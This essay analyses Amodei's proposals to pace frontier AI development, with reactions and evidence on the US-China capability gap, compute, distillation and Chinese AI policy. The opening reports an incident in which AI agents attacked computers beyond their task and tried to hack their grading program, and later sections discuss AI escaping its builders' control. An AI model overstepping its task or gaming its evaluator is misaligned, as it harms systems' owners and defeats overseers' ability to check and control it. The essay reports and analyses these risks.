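*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons for slowing down. The first is that AI has advanced much faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because labs use it to build the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. Amodei fears that this process could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results. The second reason is an incident that summer at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A swarm of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, attacked computers that nobody had asked them to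 attack and tried to hack the program that was grading them. The damage was small, but Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked machines.

Neither reason concerns China. Amodei had not learned that Chinese labs were further behind than he had thought, and he treats China as a limit on how far the United States can slow down.

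He thinks the calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense, because models then were too weak to deceive anyone or carry out cyberattacks, so researchers could not have learned much about those dangers from them. Today's models can do both. If slowing down gave researchers "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of ability, he believes they could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. They would use the time to work on alignment, testing, interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), and running the labs with fewer mistakes.

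His plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier lab gives outside evaluators permanent access like an employee's, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Bank supervisors who work inside banks are the precedent.
2. Labs in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Governments would have to help, because some of this coordination is legally difficult.
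3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting evaluators immediately, whatever its competitors did. He also asked for measures against China, which The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* lists as restrictions on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, stronger protection against model theft, and action against unauthorized distillation.

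The plan needs these measures because the extra time Amodei wants is longer than the lead he thinks the United States has. In November he wrote that American labs are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If the United States took an extra year or two while Chinese labs kept their current pace, the Chinese labs would reach the dangerous level first. Part of the extra time therefore has to come from China slowing down, either by agreement or because of the controls.

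### Five principles and a six-week delay

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) outlines a federal law that would require frontier labs to assess the risks of their models, submit to testing and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. The law would also set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which a model builds its successor with no human involvement, and provide for pacing the frontier more generally. Amodei wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and he doesn't want compliance with the federal law to protect companies from lawsuits.

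Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Amodei wants Congress to impose a speed limit that makes labs wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next one, and to let a qualified agency extend the wait. People would have that time to study the model. Research would continue with older models, so the rule would delay progress by less than the full waiting period.

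Anthropic has adopted a shorter version. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research on making future models more capable, but it can use it for safety research. It also postponed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei wants to use the time to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, and he will extend the delay if he isn't satisfied by January. He said no safety or security incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic has also paused general releases of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse.

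Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial". That is 12% to 23% of a lead of 6 to 12 months, but the United States would lose that much only if no other American lab took Anthropic's place. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Some of the delay may also protect the lead by making the model's weights harder to steal.

### Why he won't stop altogether

Amodei calls a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits of AI are great, and he believes people can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that people could not build AI safely.

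Of Amodei's three reasons for refusing to pause, only the fear that authoritarian states would build advanced AI first depends on China. The other two would remain even if Beijing agreed to a verified pause. The blogger thezvi asks whether Amodei would consider an indefinite pause desirable if every relevant country joined, and suspects that he would not. thezvi also says Amodei doesn't explain why he thinks he can build AI safely, or why he expects to notice in time if he can't. These criticisms are fair. Readers who think Amodei refuses because of China may expect an agreement with Beijing to change his position.

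According to thezvi, Amodei answers the China objection to a slowdown short of a pause by saying that the United States has other ways to restrain China, must weigh that concern against safety, and is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. Amodei backs three bills, the MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security acts. thezvi agrees with him and would go further, because he thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei believes, especially if Chinese labs had to advance the frontier themselves.

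Amodei also wants a lead for his own company because he believes that a leading lab can pull its competitors toward better safety practices, as job candidates and customers start to ask for them. He admits that being ahead also accelerates the whole field. thezvi replies that Anthropic is therefore running two races at once and drawing others into both, and that this is a bad trade if even the best lab's safety practices are inadequate. This lead is over other American labs, so the argument for it would be just as strong or weak if China had no AI industry.

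### Support from rivals, refusal from Trump

Pacing already had support inside the labs. Fortune (2026) described a July letter in which AI company employees asked for ways to verify a slowdown and to hold every company to the same rules at the same time.

Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier", said OpenAI had been discussing it for weeks, and promised to admit evaluators on the same terms. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, posted "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither man endorsed the whole plan. Hassabis also supported it in general terms, but according to TVN24's *Chiny wbrew trendowi*, none of the three addressed what Amodei proposed to do about China. They may well accept that part, but a slowdown without it would be a different policy and, by Amodei's estimate of the lead, a much riskier one.

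President Trump refused the next day. "We're leading China in AI," he said, "and frankly I want to keep it that way because whoever wins AI wins." He blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerating the dangers, according to NDTV's *Chinese Media Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call*. His reply assumes that a lead only has value if the leader keeps all of it. Amodei thinks a country that never uses any of its lead for safety gets little benefit from it. Trump's position makes sense if the danger from AI is small, as he says it is, so he and Amodei disagree much more about that danger than about China. Later that month the White House and several companies signed a voluntary accord that, according to Amodei, recommended steps similar to his plan for evaluators.

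### The listing and the charge of capture

Anthropic was preparing to go public when the September essay appeared. The company began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November, eleven days before Amodei published Part 2. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, describes interpretations ranging from a marketing ploy for the listing to a proposal far too weak for the danger.

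Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom. But he objects that Anthropic was winning the commercial race at the time, with two profitable quarters in a row, and that the leaders of such a company should not set the pace for everyone. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video startup, worries about the regulators. He argues that Amodei spends pages on aligning AI but none on aligning the officials who could switch it off. He expects the biggest labs, which can afford many lawyers, to write the rules and then shut newcomers out.

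Le Pogam's fear is reasonable for a startup that hopes to train frontier models, since it would face audits and waiting periods that Anthropic did not face as it grew. The proposed speed limit would also hurt Anthropic in some ways. A waiting period does the most harm to a lab that relies heavily on its own newest models, and Claude writes more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merges into its systems. But a speed limit would also slow any competitor about to overtake Anthropic. The effect on Anthropic's position depends on who is ahead when the law takes effect, which Amodei can't know.

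Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* makes a more specific charge about the six-week delay, that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or will see the day pretraining starts. Anthropic also kept releasing the products that bring in revenue, including a new version of its Fable model ten days before the listing. It had already disclosed the delay in the prospectus it filed on 26 October, which listed a postponement of "more than a month" among the risks to investors. Tech Trenches concedes that the delay was probably real, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. The shares rose about 7% on the day of the essay, but a large index was adding the stock that day, which forces some funds to buy it.

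The prospectus is the best evidence on either side. If Anthropic had invented the delay to impress investors, it would probably not have listed it as a danger to their money. The critics may be right, though, that publicizing the delay after the listing was good advertising. Embedded evaluators could settle the question of dates by checking the company's records, but thezvi reports that the labs have not given them the full access of an employee, partly to protect intellectual property.

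### How Beijing read it

The day after the September essay, *Targeting China's AI* in the state-backed Global Times called it a "Cold War playbook". The article said Amodei proposes to choke off China first, to widen the gap, and only then to negotiate a slowdown on American terms. It identified the same restrictions on chips, distillation and model theft that The Indian Express lists, and concluded that the true purpose was to preserve an American monopoly. Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that fearmongering and confrontation would only disrupt the global governance of AI.

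The newspaper describes the measures accurately but is wrong to call them a hidden agenda. Amodei has argued openly since 2024 for limiting China's access to chips. The wish to hold China back also doesn't explain the rest of the plan, since evaluators and waiting periods restrict American labs. The newspaper makes a stronger point about the order of events. A government has little reason to agree to slow down when the request comes from a rival that is working to keep it behind.

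Some Western readers have the same worry. Falcucci, in *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, a reader's letter to The Straits Times, points out that Amodei calls China a "grave danger" in the essay that asks for its cooperation. Falcucci would start from what both sides stand to lose, as American and Soviet negotiators did in Cold War arms talks. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, also thinks that China will never accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place. He proposes that the United States use the controls as a bargaining chip, threatening to throttle China's AI and giving up the threat in return for limits on both countries. If the aim is an agreement, that is a better use of the controls than Amodei's, though the United States would lose part of the lead Amodei wants to preserve.

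### Whether a slowdown would hand China the lead

Amodei told CBS News that the "toughest dilemma" in his proposal was what to do if China chose not to slow down. Sacks's remark that every month counts was based on an estimated American lead of six to nine months. This concern about China is the most common objection to pacing, and it assumes that Chinese labs would keep moving at the same speed while American labs slowed.

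ChinaTalk disputes that assumption by considering two ways to slow down. The government could limit what labs put into research, such as computing power or the use of AI to automate it. The United States would then lose a good part of its lead but probably not all of it. Alternatively, labs could keep building at full speed but wait longer to release each new model. Suppose Chinese labs gain about six months of progress by learning from American models. If American labs kept their models private for six more months, Chinese labs would lose roughly six months of models to learn from, and the balance between the countries might hardly change.

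OpenAI's logarithmic rule for computing power helps explain why limits on inputs would reduce the American lead less than one might expect. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* puts American AI computing power at about 16 times China's, or four doublings. If American labs gave up half of their computing power, they would still have eight times as much as China, or three doublings, so their advantage measured in doublings would shrink by 25%. This calculation is only a rough guide, since American labs divide their computing power among themselves and use much of it to serve customers.

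ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could regulate without necessarily needing a deal with China. That is plausible for modest measures. Holding back finished models would give up the least of the lead, but it would do little about recursive self-improvement, the danger that worries Amodei most, because a lab can use an unreleased model to build its successor. Limits on research would address that danger directly, but they would also use up the lead.

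### Why the premises for racing make racing dangerous

*The Manhattan Trap* (2025), by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, goes further than the claim that the United States can spend its lead on safety. It argues that a race to superintelligence would defeat its own purpose. A government would race because it believes that superintelligence gives a decisive advantage to whoever builds it first, and that rival governments know this. The same beliefs imply that the race is dangerous. A rival that expects permanent defeat has a reason to attack first, as Aschenbrenner concedes. An AI strong enough to overpower a superpower may be strong enough to escape its builders' control, especially if they were in a hurry. If they do keep control, the few people in charge could escape the checks of their own democracy.

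Rendall and colleagues name a slightly different set of dangers: being overtaken, war, and loss of control.

Premise 1, that Chinese developers are close, is a reason both for and against racing. The closer they are, the more urgent racing seems, but the more likely China is to end up ahead even if the United States races.

A race could lead to war in several ways. It would speed up the automation of weapons and shorten the time for decisions in a crisis, perhaps even decisions about nuclear launches. AI is harder to measure than missiles, which inspectors can count, so two governments could each believe that they would win a war. A crisis over Taiwan, which makes much of the world's supply of advanced chips, might also be more likely to end in fighting if one side feared that the other was about to gain a decisive advantage. Rendall and colleagues admit that policymakers may dismiss superintelligence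 as science fiction, and that it is hard to imagine either country attacking a nuclear power over research that looks harmless. But they point out that the United States risked nuclear war over Cuba in 1962 to stop a shift in power that it found unacceptable.

Rendall and colleagues consider loss of control the new danger. AGI is faster and easier to build without regard for safety, so developers who skip safety work have an advantage in a close race. A race also encourages secrecy and makes it harder for American and Chinese researchers to cooperate on alignment. When developers disagree about what is safe, the least cautious one decides for all of them. Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang do not oppose competition with China, but they and Dan Hendrycks warn, in a passage Rendall and colleagues quote, that officials in a race might accept a 10% or greater risk of losing control rather than fall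 behind.

*The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) directs the same reasoning at Amodei. Bauschard accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but he asks why assume that the United States would still control AI if it became powerful enough to outweigh factories, energy, alliances and everything else that makes a country strong.

A defender of racing can answer that AI could be decisive in war and still do what its owners tell it, so the winner would get the military advantage without the disaster. Nobody can rule this out. In a 2023 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite, 40% of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043, so most put the odds lower. But high stakes alone can't settle premise 6, that the gain outweighs the risk, because the more powerful someone expects AI to be, the more a lead is worth and the worse an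 accident or a war over it would be.

Aschenbrenner's plan is meant to escape this trap by racing first and then using the lead to be careful. Rendall and colleagues doubt that it would work. It assumes that the United States could reach superintelligence without provoking China to attack, and that an American monopoly would not produce a dictator at home. It also assumes that the government would want to use its lead for safety, and they see little concern for alignment in the Trump administration. Trump's answer to Amodei supports them on this point, since a lead adds little safety if the people in charge of it regard every month of delay as a loss.

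### If China goes ahead regardless

Supporters of racing reply that restraint is useless against a rival who won't hold back. Whether they are right depends on how much danger a second racer adds. In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, each country scores 3 if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one races, it scores 4 and the other scores 0. Suppose, purely for illustration, that when one country races it creates a danger that takes 2 points from each country, since an AI that escaped control would harm the loser too. A lone racer now scores 2 and its rival scores −2. If China holds back, the United States does better to hold back too, scoring 3 instead of 2.

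If China races, whether the United States should race too depends on how dangerous it is for both to race. If both do, each gets 2 points minus the loss from that danger, while a country that holds back gets −2. Holding back is therefore better only if the loss exceeds 4 points. For that to happen with these numbers, American entry into the race would have to more than double the danger that China's racing creates alone.

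Nobody knows the real numbers, but the objection that China will race anyway is incomplete without some estimate of them. American racing may add a good deal of risk because Chinese labs follow American ones closely. If American labs sped up, Chinese labs would too, and both countries would have less time to prepare for dangerous systems. But if Beijing reached superintelligence alone, the United States might lose far more than 2 points, and someone who believes that will want to race at almost any risk.

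Rendall and colleagues recommend that American and Chinese researchers work together on alignment, which they could do even if their governments agreed on nothing else. This makes sense in all of these cases because whichever country built superintelligence first would then be more likely to know how to control it. Rendall and colleagues expect limits on development to be harder to maintain, since better algorithms will probably one day let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware.

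## How far Chinese models trail American ones

Amodei's plan allows democracies to slow down by no more than their lead over China. He puts that lead at 6 to 12 months, and Sacks put it at 6 to 9. Jensen Huang has warned that China is "just nanoseconds behind", according to 80,000 Hours. Huang, whose company sells chips, was exaggerating, but independent researchers also reach very different estimates, depending on what they compare.

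### Counting the months

Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI, combines a model's results on many tests into one score, its Capabilities Index. Epoch estimates each test's difficulty (the ability a model needs to score 50%) and slope (how sharply results improve with ability). It then finds the level of ability that best explains all of a model's results, which lets it compare models that have taken different tests.

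Epoch measures the lag by taking the best Chinese score on a given day and finding the last day on which the best American model scored no higher. It treats scores within one point of each other as equal. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and no Chinese model passed it until May 2024, so the lag reached its maximum of 14 months. From 2023 to the end of 2025 the lag averaged seven months and never fell below four.

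Labs release models only a few times a year, so the lag grows by a day every day between Chinese releases and shrinks when the next one comes out. At the end of 2025 no Chinese model had passed o3, which OpenAI had released in April, so the lag was more than eight months. The scores are also uncertain. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max scored 145.3, with a margin of error from 139.8 to 153.2. The best models have gained about 14 points a year since September 2024, by Epoch AI's count, so that margin covers eleven months of progress. The three-year average is much more reliable than any single reading.

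Epoch also measures the gap by release dates, which can hide part of the American lead. Anthropic's staff were using Mythos Preview about six weeks before selected partners got it. eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* quotes a Chinese industry speaker who thinks the gap may be widening because American companies have many unreleased models.

### Why 2.7% and seven months can both be true

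Stanford University's 2026 AI Index put the best American model 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one in March 2026. The Next Web (2026) reported that the gap had "collapsed" from between 17.5 and 31.6 percentage points in May 2023. The gap in scores has certainly shrunk, but it is unclear by how much because the figures are in different units.

A percentage gap in scores doesn't measure how long the follower needs to catch up. On Epoch's index, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154.0 in November 2025, when the best Chinese score was Qwen3-Max's 145.3. The difference of 8.7 points is less than 6%, but at 14 points a year, gaining 8.7 points takes about seven and a half months.

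The percentage also depends on where the scale starts. If Epoch subtracted 100 from every score, the two models would have 54.0 and 45.3, and the gap would rise to 16% with no change in either model. The conversion into months depends on how fast the leaders are improving. If the best score on some scale rose by 3% a year, a gap of 2.7% would equal almost eleven months.

Tests with a maximum mark can also understate the gap between models, because strong models bunch together near the top. DeepSeek trained a much smaller model to imitate its R1. R1 scored 97.3% and the small model 92.8% on MATH, a set of competition problems, but they scored 71.5% and 49.1% on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science.

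SPAR's *Close, But How Close?* (2026) calculated the American lead with three metrics and got results from 1.4% to 6.8%. Bloomberg Intelligence found a gap of 6% in June 2026, down from 10–15% over the previous year. The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* presents that as the smallest gap yet, though it is more than double Stanford's figure from three months earlier. Percentages like these can show a trend if the method stays the same, but they are a poor guide to how far ahead the United States is in time.

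### What the government testers found

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in 2026. DeepSeek had presented the model as roughly equal to Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* reports that CAISI placed it nearer to GPT-5, which was eight months older. DeepSeek's model almost matched the best American ones in mathematics but did worse in abstract reasoning, cybersecurity and software development. CAISI concluded that the gap was widening.

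The Decoder suspects CAISI of having a political agenda, because its parent institute belongs to the Commerce Department, which runs the export controls and wants them to work. But DeepSeek had at least as much reason to overstate its own model's performance. SPAR compared 194 scores that labs had reported for their own models with independent results and found that the labs' scores were five points higher on average. American and Chinese labs overstated their results to about the same degree. Comparing one lab's own scores with independent scores for another could therefore erase most or all of the gap.

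The UK government's AI Security Institute found that open-weight models trail the frontier by a few months on cybersecurity, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei doubles down on open-weight risk stance*. Most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese, so this is close to a comparison between Chinese and American models.

CAISI's result and the British one aren't directly comparable, because CAISI examined one company's model across several skills, while the British finding covers open-weight models in general but only their cyber skill. Cyber skill is probably the more relevant measure for someone who fears that the Communist Party would use AI to attack American infrastructure.

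### Kimi K3 and the models after it

Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. With 2.8 trillion parameters, it was by far the largest open-weight model yet. Axios published *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) the next day. According to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.*, Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, argued in the report "China has caught up in frontier AI" that Kimi K3 had overturned the belief that Chinese models trailed American ones by six to eight months.

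An independent analyst, scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, worked out the gap in several ways.

| Comparison | Result for Kimi K3 |
|---|---|
| Moonshot's own 35 tests | Beats GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12 |
| Artificial Analysis index | 1.2 to 1.6 months behind |
| Epoch's index, by nearest American models | 4.4 to 5.3 months behind |
| Epoch's index, by long-term trend | 6.1 months behind |
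| Epoch's index, time for China to match Mythos Preview | About 11 months |

The first two comparisons favor Kimi K3 because of the tests they include. Moonshot's list had no cybersecurity tests and little serious mathematics, and 24 of the 35 tests measured vision or the ability to act as an agent. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, gives 58% of the weight in its index to agent work and short coding tasks, which suit Kimi K3. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, Kimi K3 scored below a seven-month-old OpenAI model. scaling01 had to calculate Kimi K3's score on Epoch's index from early results, so those rows are provisional.

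Most estimates measure how long ago American models were as good as China's best model is today. The last row is different because scaling01 also forecast when a Chinese model would be as good as Mythos Preview. The forecast is the relevant estimate if the fear is that Beijing will get a dangerous capability, because it covers the time when only American companies have it. It is also less certain. The range from scaling01 is roughly 9 to 14 months, while 80,000 Hours expects China to have any American capability about six months later.

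Axios had warned that new American models might restore the gap, and they did. By November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had 65 points on the Artificial Analysis index and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 47, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. These scores aren't directly comparable with July's, because Artificial Analysis had since changed its method in a way that lowered Chinese models' scores somewhat. Epoch put GLM-5.3, from China's Zhipu AI (also known as Z.ai), six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5, close to the long-run average gap. So Kimi K3 narrowed the gap for a few months, at a time when scaling01 thought American labs were holding back their best models.

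### What keeps China behind

The United States makes about 50 times as much AI computing power as China, according to 80,000 Hours. David Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, a think tank, cites similar estimates. They put Huawei's 2026 output at the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips, and American output at 6.89 million. But 80,000 Hours estimates that the United States can use only 16 times as much computing power as China, because Chinese companies also use American chips. By the end of 2027, those chips will provide about two-thirds of China's AI computing power.

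Chinese companies get American chips in several ways besides licensed sales. In 2026 they bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards normally used for gaming and design, which fall just under the limits in the export rules. One smuggling network moved, or tried to move, at least $160 million in AI chips, and in one case smugglers replaced Nvidia's labels with those of a made-up brand. Renting is the largest source. In 2025 four Chinese engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia, where they had rented about 300 servers. They carried their training data in suitcases, each holding 15 hard drives, because sending it over the internet could have taken months.

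Enforcement has made a difference. After Malaysia, under American pressure, began requiring export permits for AI chips, Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80%. According to Tom's Hardware, Reuters reported in November that Zhipu had delayed its releases because it could rent fewer advanced chips.

Other estimates of the compute ratio are much lower. Just Security cites an October 2025 Federal Reserve analysis that puts the American share of the world's high-end AI computing power at 74% and China's at 14%, a ratio of about five. In *Why America Wins*, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, also uses a ratio of five and expects it to give the United States a lead of only three to six months. The group notes that each country splits its chips among many companies and uses some of them for purposes other than AI. ChinaTalk's *Chinese AI Will Match America's*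 adds that export controls are better at holding back a whole industry than at stopping any one company from training a good model.

Researchers whom 80,000 Hours cites estimate that computing power alone would put China about 13 months behind. If the United States has 16 times as much compute, that is four doublings, so each doubling would add a little over three months to the lag. If it had only five times as much, the same rule would give a lag of about seven and a half months. That is roughly the gap people observe, so there would be very little left for other factors to explain. The case that China depends heavily on copying American models is therefore only as strong as the estimate that the United States has 16 times as much compute.

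### Better algorithms

Chinese labs have made good use of the chips they have. Epoch estimates that DeepSeek trained R1 with about a tenth of the computing power that OpenAI used for o1, although its figure for o1 is a guess. In *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) found that after the American export controls in 2022, China's research shifted toward methods that save computing power, such as compressing models. The timing suggests that the controls encouraged this work, though Jin and colleagues show only a correlation.

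Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) doubts that cleverness can make up for a tenfold shortage of chips. Epoch, like Anthropic, expects the labs with the most chips to make the most discoveries, because experiments take up most of a lab's computing power. OpenAI and Google developed many of the field's main advances, including reasoning models. Copying published ideas helps followers more, but even a lab that understood a rival's new method on the day of its release would need perhaps three months to train a model with it.

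### How much China owes to distillation

Distillation, training on a stronger model's answers, is the most disputed explanation for China's progress. American labs now use more than half their computing power for reinforcement learning, in which a model tries to solve problems and learns from its successes. This takes a lot of computation because many attempts fail. A lab that trains on the successful answers of another lab's model avoids much of that computation. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* describes a small DeepSeek model whose score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8% after it trained on 800,000 examples from the company's strongest model.

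Anthropic reported in September 2026 that five Chinese companies had collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months, and that Alibaba alone had exchanged 151 million with Claude in three months. These numbers are about ten times those in its earlier accusation against DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. Epoch estimates that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens (pieces of words), while about 4 billion are enough to distill DeepSeek's R1. If these figures are right, the companies had plenty of material, but we can't tell from the volume how much it improved their models.

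The Institute for Progress estimates that distillation roughly halves the gap, according to 80,000 Hours, which compares this to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips. That matches the estimate for compute, since four times as many chips is two doublings, half of four doublings. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft also thinks the gap could nearly double without distillation. Epoch is more cautious, and thinks distillation might save a lab several times its computing power, but probably not ten times.

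Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, strongly disagrees that Chinese progress would stop or slow substantially without access to American models. Beren accepts that a stronger model's answers are very useful early in training, when a model has not yet learned to reason, but denies that they are the main source of progress. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* reviewed Anthropic's account of what three labs had used Claude for and judged the effect "very mixed". Both are informed opinions that give no alternative estimate in months, so they weaken confidence in the figure of one half without replacing it.

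Several leading Chinese labs deny that distillation explains their advances, Tom's Hardware reports. Chinese officials defended the practice when American officials raised it at meetings in Chengdu in July, according to a US official quoted in The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. They called it a standard technique and said they were open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property, but made no firm commitments. The article carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, which found that distillation had spread from research into ordinary industrial use in China, with Beijing's encouragement.

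The officials are right that distillation is common. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, notes that OpenAI sells customers tools for distilling OpenAI's models, and it uses the term "adversarial distillation" only for what the Chinese companies are accused of. A lab that opens thousands of fake accounts to get around a competitor's restrictions is doing something different from those customers, but distillation saves it the same number of months whether or not this counts as theft.

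AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* reports that ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, banned the company's AI division from distilling other companies' models. The Information reported that he wanted to avoid angering the White House. The Chinese outlet LatePost reported another reason, that copying Claude could keep closing the gap but would hardly let ByteDance get ahead.

American labs are now running something like an experiment on how much distillation helps Chinese models. Anthropic says its new defenses have cut the amount of data that distillers collect by 90% to 99%, though it warns that this may not last. The defenses might reduce its revenue by 5% to 7%, which suggests that it takes the problem seriously. If distillation is worth half the gap, Chinese models should fall noticeably further behind during 2027. Tom's Hardware already mentions a gap of nine months. But Washington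 tightened its rules on renting chips abroad that same autumn, so either the defenses or the rules could explain a wider gap. If the gap stays at six or seven months despite both, Beren will look right.

### Which gap each use of the argument needs

Competition with China justifies moving faster only if the gap is narrow, since a five-year lead would not be in danger, and if speed protects the lead. Speed is less likely to protect it if Chinese labs stay close by learning from American models, because releasing a model three months earlier also lets them learn from it three months earlier. Speed protects the lead better when an American lab keeps its newest model to itself and uses it for research, or when Chinese labs have too few chips to use what they learn.

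The case for export controls depends more on whether a lack of chips is holding China back than on the size of the gap. There is fairly good evidence that it is, including the estimate of 13 months and the delays at Zhipu. Even the lower estimates put American computing power at about five times China's.

American labs can slow down and keep their lead only if the gap is wide or China can be made to slow down too. A lead of six or seven months would be long enough for Anthropic's six-week delay, but not for the extra year or two Amodei wants. La Opinión's *El plan de Anthropic y OpenAI para desacelerar la IA* cites Stanford's 2.7% and Epoch's seven months as proof that China is too close for America to slow down. Only Epoch's figure is relevant to how long a slowdown could last, and it supports a short one.

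Almost nobody says how large a lead would be enough. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Zilan Qian describes a trip to Washington where several people told her that the United States should get further ahead so that it could be more comfortable with pacing. When she asked how far ahead was far enough, nobody had a clear answer. Sacks's remark that every month counts doesn't answer the question either, since it could apply to a lead of two months or twenty.

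Neither Amodei nor Sacks has said what measurement would change his mind. Amodei comes closest to naming a condition, since under his plan democracies would have no room to slow down on their own if their lead were zero. But he has not said how large a lead would be enough, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier* he wants it "as large as possible". Anthropic's figure of 12 to 24 months is a target for policy in 2028.

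## Whether China's government is racing to build AGI

An American lead of six or seven months is less secure if China's government is making an all-out effort to close it. Premise 2 of the China argument is that Beijing wants a lead in AI and would use it harmfully. American officials and executives often make a stronger version of the first claim, that China is racing to AGI. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, told a House committee in April 2026 that the goal of Chinese policymakers is "not to achieve AGI" but to use AI as a general-purpose technology that improves many industries and services (Chan 2026).

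### What Beijing's plans ask for

The State Council's 2017 plan called for China to lead the world in AI by 2030, with an industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan for AI itself and 10 trillion for related businesses. In its "AI Plus" opinions of August 2025, the State Council told ministries and local governments to bring AI into science, industry, consumer products and public services. It wanted AI agents and smart devices to reach 70% adoption by 2027 and 90% by 2030. China could meet these sales and adoption targets with models that stay a year behind the best American ones.

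In April 2023 the Politburo, the two dozen officials at the top of the Communist Party, called for attention to developing 通用人工智能 and preventing its risks. Translators usually render the phrase as AGI, but it can also mean general-purpose AI. ChatGPT was then the best-known example of general-purpose AI, so the phrase alone doesn't show that the Politburo had human-level machines in mind. Two years later Xi Jinping told a Politburo study session that China's AI work should be self-reliant and geared to applications.

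According to Chan, the Five-Year Plan of March 2026 has a similar emphasis. One of its major priorities is "embodied AI", meaning AI in robots and other machines. Its call for "extraordinary measures" concerns breaking through American export controls, especially on semiconductors.

Thousands of officials work from these plans, so a secret program is unlikely to appear in one, but its spending and chips would be harder to hide.

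### Where the money and chips go

Alibaba plans to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, or about $18 billion a year. Microsoft alone spent roughly $80 billion in 2025, and Chan put the 2026 plans of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft at $650 billion, an average of more than $160 billion each. Chinese companies may be spending less because they don't want to race or because they can't. Export controls limit the chips they can buy, and they have far less capital than their American competitors.

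The state has more money than the companies. The 1 trillion yuan investment that Amadori and colleagues cite appears to be the $138 billion national venture capital fund that Chan describes, and embodied AI is one of the fund's key targets. Even if Beijing spent all of it on AI over five years, that would be about $28 billion a year, roughly a third of what Microsoft spent in 2025.

China does have a crash program for chips, which Chan compares to the Manhattan Project. Huawei coordinates a network of foundries and equipment makers, and the government supports companies that are trying to replace foreign chipmaking machines. A laboratory in Shenzhen has built a prototype of the most advanced kind of machine, which China can't buy, though commercial use is probably years away. Chinese chips made up 41% of China's AI chip market in 2025, whereas Nvidia had held at least 90% before 2023. Beijing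 clearly can concentrate an industry on one goal, but China's AI developers are separate companies, many of them short of computing power.

A government preparing to race to AGI later would also want this chip program, but Chan attributes the program's urgency to American restrictions, first the Trump administration's measures against Huawei and then the Biden administration's controls of 2022 and 2023. Beijing had wanted its own chip industry for decades before these restrictions.

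The best evidence that Beijing isn't in an all-out race now is that it left some 600,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips waiting in Hong Kong. A government that expected AGI within two or three years, and meant to get there first, would take every chip it could. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, attributes the shortage of Chinese orders to China's effort to build its own chip industry, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Giving up computing power today to help domestic chipmakers makes sense for a government that expects the contest to last decades.

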